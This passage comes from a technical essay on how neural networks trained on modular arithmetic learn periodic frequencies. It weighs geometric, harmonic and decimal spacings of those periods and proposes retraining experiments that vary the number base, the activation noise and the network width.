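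One advantage of artificial networks is that researchers can train them many times. McCracken and colleagues used 500 random seeds for each architecture when they counted the frequencies learned for moduli of 59 and 66. If 500 networks each learned four periods spaced at random on a logarithmic scale, about 13 sets would pass. A much larger number would be good evidence of regular spacing, though not of its cause.

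A researcher could compare the spacings directly by fitting each pattern to the measured periods and penalising patterns with more adjustable numbers. A geometric progression has two, its longest period and its ratio. A harmonic series also has two, its base period and the whole number at which it starts. The decimal pattern has almost nothing to adjust, and it fits periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 exactly, whereas the best-fitting geometric progression gives 2.1, 4.6, 9.8 and 20.9.

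### An exact progression from the order of the data

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained a network whose main frequencies double exactly, for a reason unrelated to saving units. The task was addition modulo 9,973, with 300,000 training pairs, or 0.3 per cent of all possible pairs. When training used the same order on every pass, sorted using a stride of 99, the network reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on the test pairs after 487 passes. With the pairs reshuffled before each pass, accuracy was only 0.3 per cent after 5,000 passes.

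The first strong frequency was 101 (9,973 divided by the stride, rounded), followed by 202, 404, 808, 1,616 and 3,232. Their periods halve at each step, from 98.7 down to 3.1, so they would pass any test for a geometric progression. The doubling may arise because multiplying a wave by itself produces a wave of twice the frequency, and networks that add angles have to multiply waves.

Frequency 101 was the strongest in the embeddings for all six random seeds LeDoux tried, even though each seed also changed the training pairs. With a fixed random order, the strongest frequency was instead 2,205 and later 3,234. Since a repeated order can favour particular frequencies, any test for economy should reshuffle the training examples before every pass.

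### Changing the conditions

Different causes can produce the same spacing, so the best way to tell them apart is to retrain the network under different conditions. The table shows what four explanations predict. "Fewest cells" is the original grid-cell argument, and "fewest dimensions" is the recount in which each wave takes two dimensions. "Symmetry" refers to waves that come from regular patterns in the data, like those for the months.

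| Change | Fewest cells | Fewest dimensions | Notation | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different number base or tokenizer | Same ratio | Same ratio | Periods follow the new notation | Same periods |
| Longer range, same precision | More periods, same ratio | More periods, same ratio | More periods in the same pattern | All periods stretch, and more short ones appear |
| More activation noise | Same ratio, fewer periods | Smaller ratio | Same periods | Weak waves disappear |
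| More units | Same ratio | Same or larger ratio | Same periods | More waves, with the old ones unchanged |
| Higher activity cost | Same ratio | Ratio moves towards about 2.7 | Same periods | Weak waves disappear |

If the starting weights determine the periods, they should instead vary from one seed to the next under all these conditions.

Fu and colleagues have already varied the base and the tokenizer, and the periods changed with the notation. Their networks used the same weights for reading and writing numbers, which may have made the embeddings encode remainders more strongly than usual. Repeating the experiment with separate weights would show how much this mattered. Base 16 is particularly useful because no remainders could be read from the network trained in it, so something other than notation may determine its frequencies. Training many networks in that base would show whether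 their apparently arbitrary frequencies have any regular spacing.

Changing the range is less informative in base 10, because each tenfold increase adds three periods to the decimal pattern and a constant ratio of 2.3 would also add about three. Base 35 would separate the two explanations better, because the ratios between its successive divisors 5, 7 and 35 are 1.4 and 5, which are too different to fit a constant ratio.

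Varying the activation noise is the best way to test whether the limit is the number of cells or the number of dimensions. If dimensions are scarce, doubling the noise should roughly halve the largest workable ratio, whereas the grid-cell argument, which counts cells, predicts no change. The experimenter would have to fix the overall size of the activations, because otherwise the network could offset the noise by increasing the amplitude of its waves.

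Changing the network's width requires more care. Dorrell and colleagues show that a module with more neurons can have sharper peaks and therefore more overtones, so a wider network could gain spikes in its Fourier transform without gaining modules.

Width also determines whether a network is under pressure to use few units. In one dimension, a winner-take-all code needs at most 5 per cent more cells than the minimum at any ratio from about 2.05 to 3.84. In a network with plenty of spare units, the need to save units would therefore do little to favour one ratio in that range over another, or to keep the ratios equal. The test should use networks barely wide enough to learn the task. If the need to save units sets the spacing, the ratios should be most nearly equal in those networks and become less equal as units are added.
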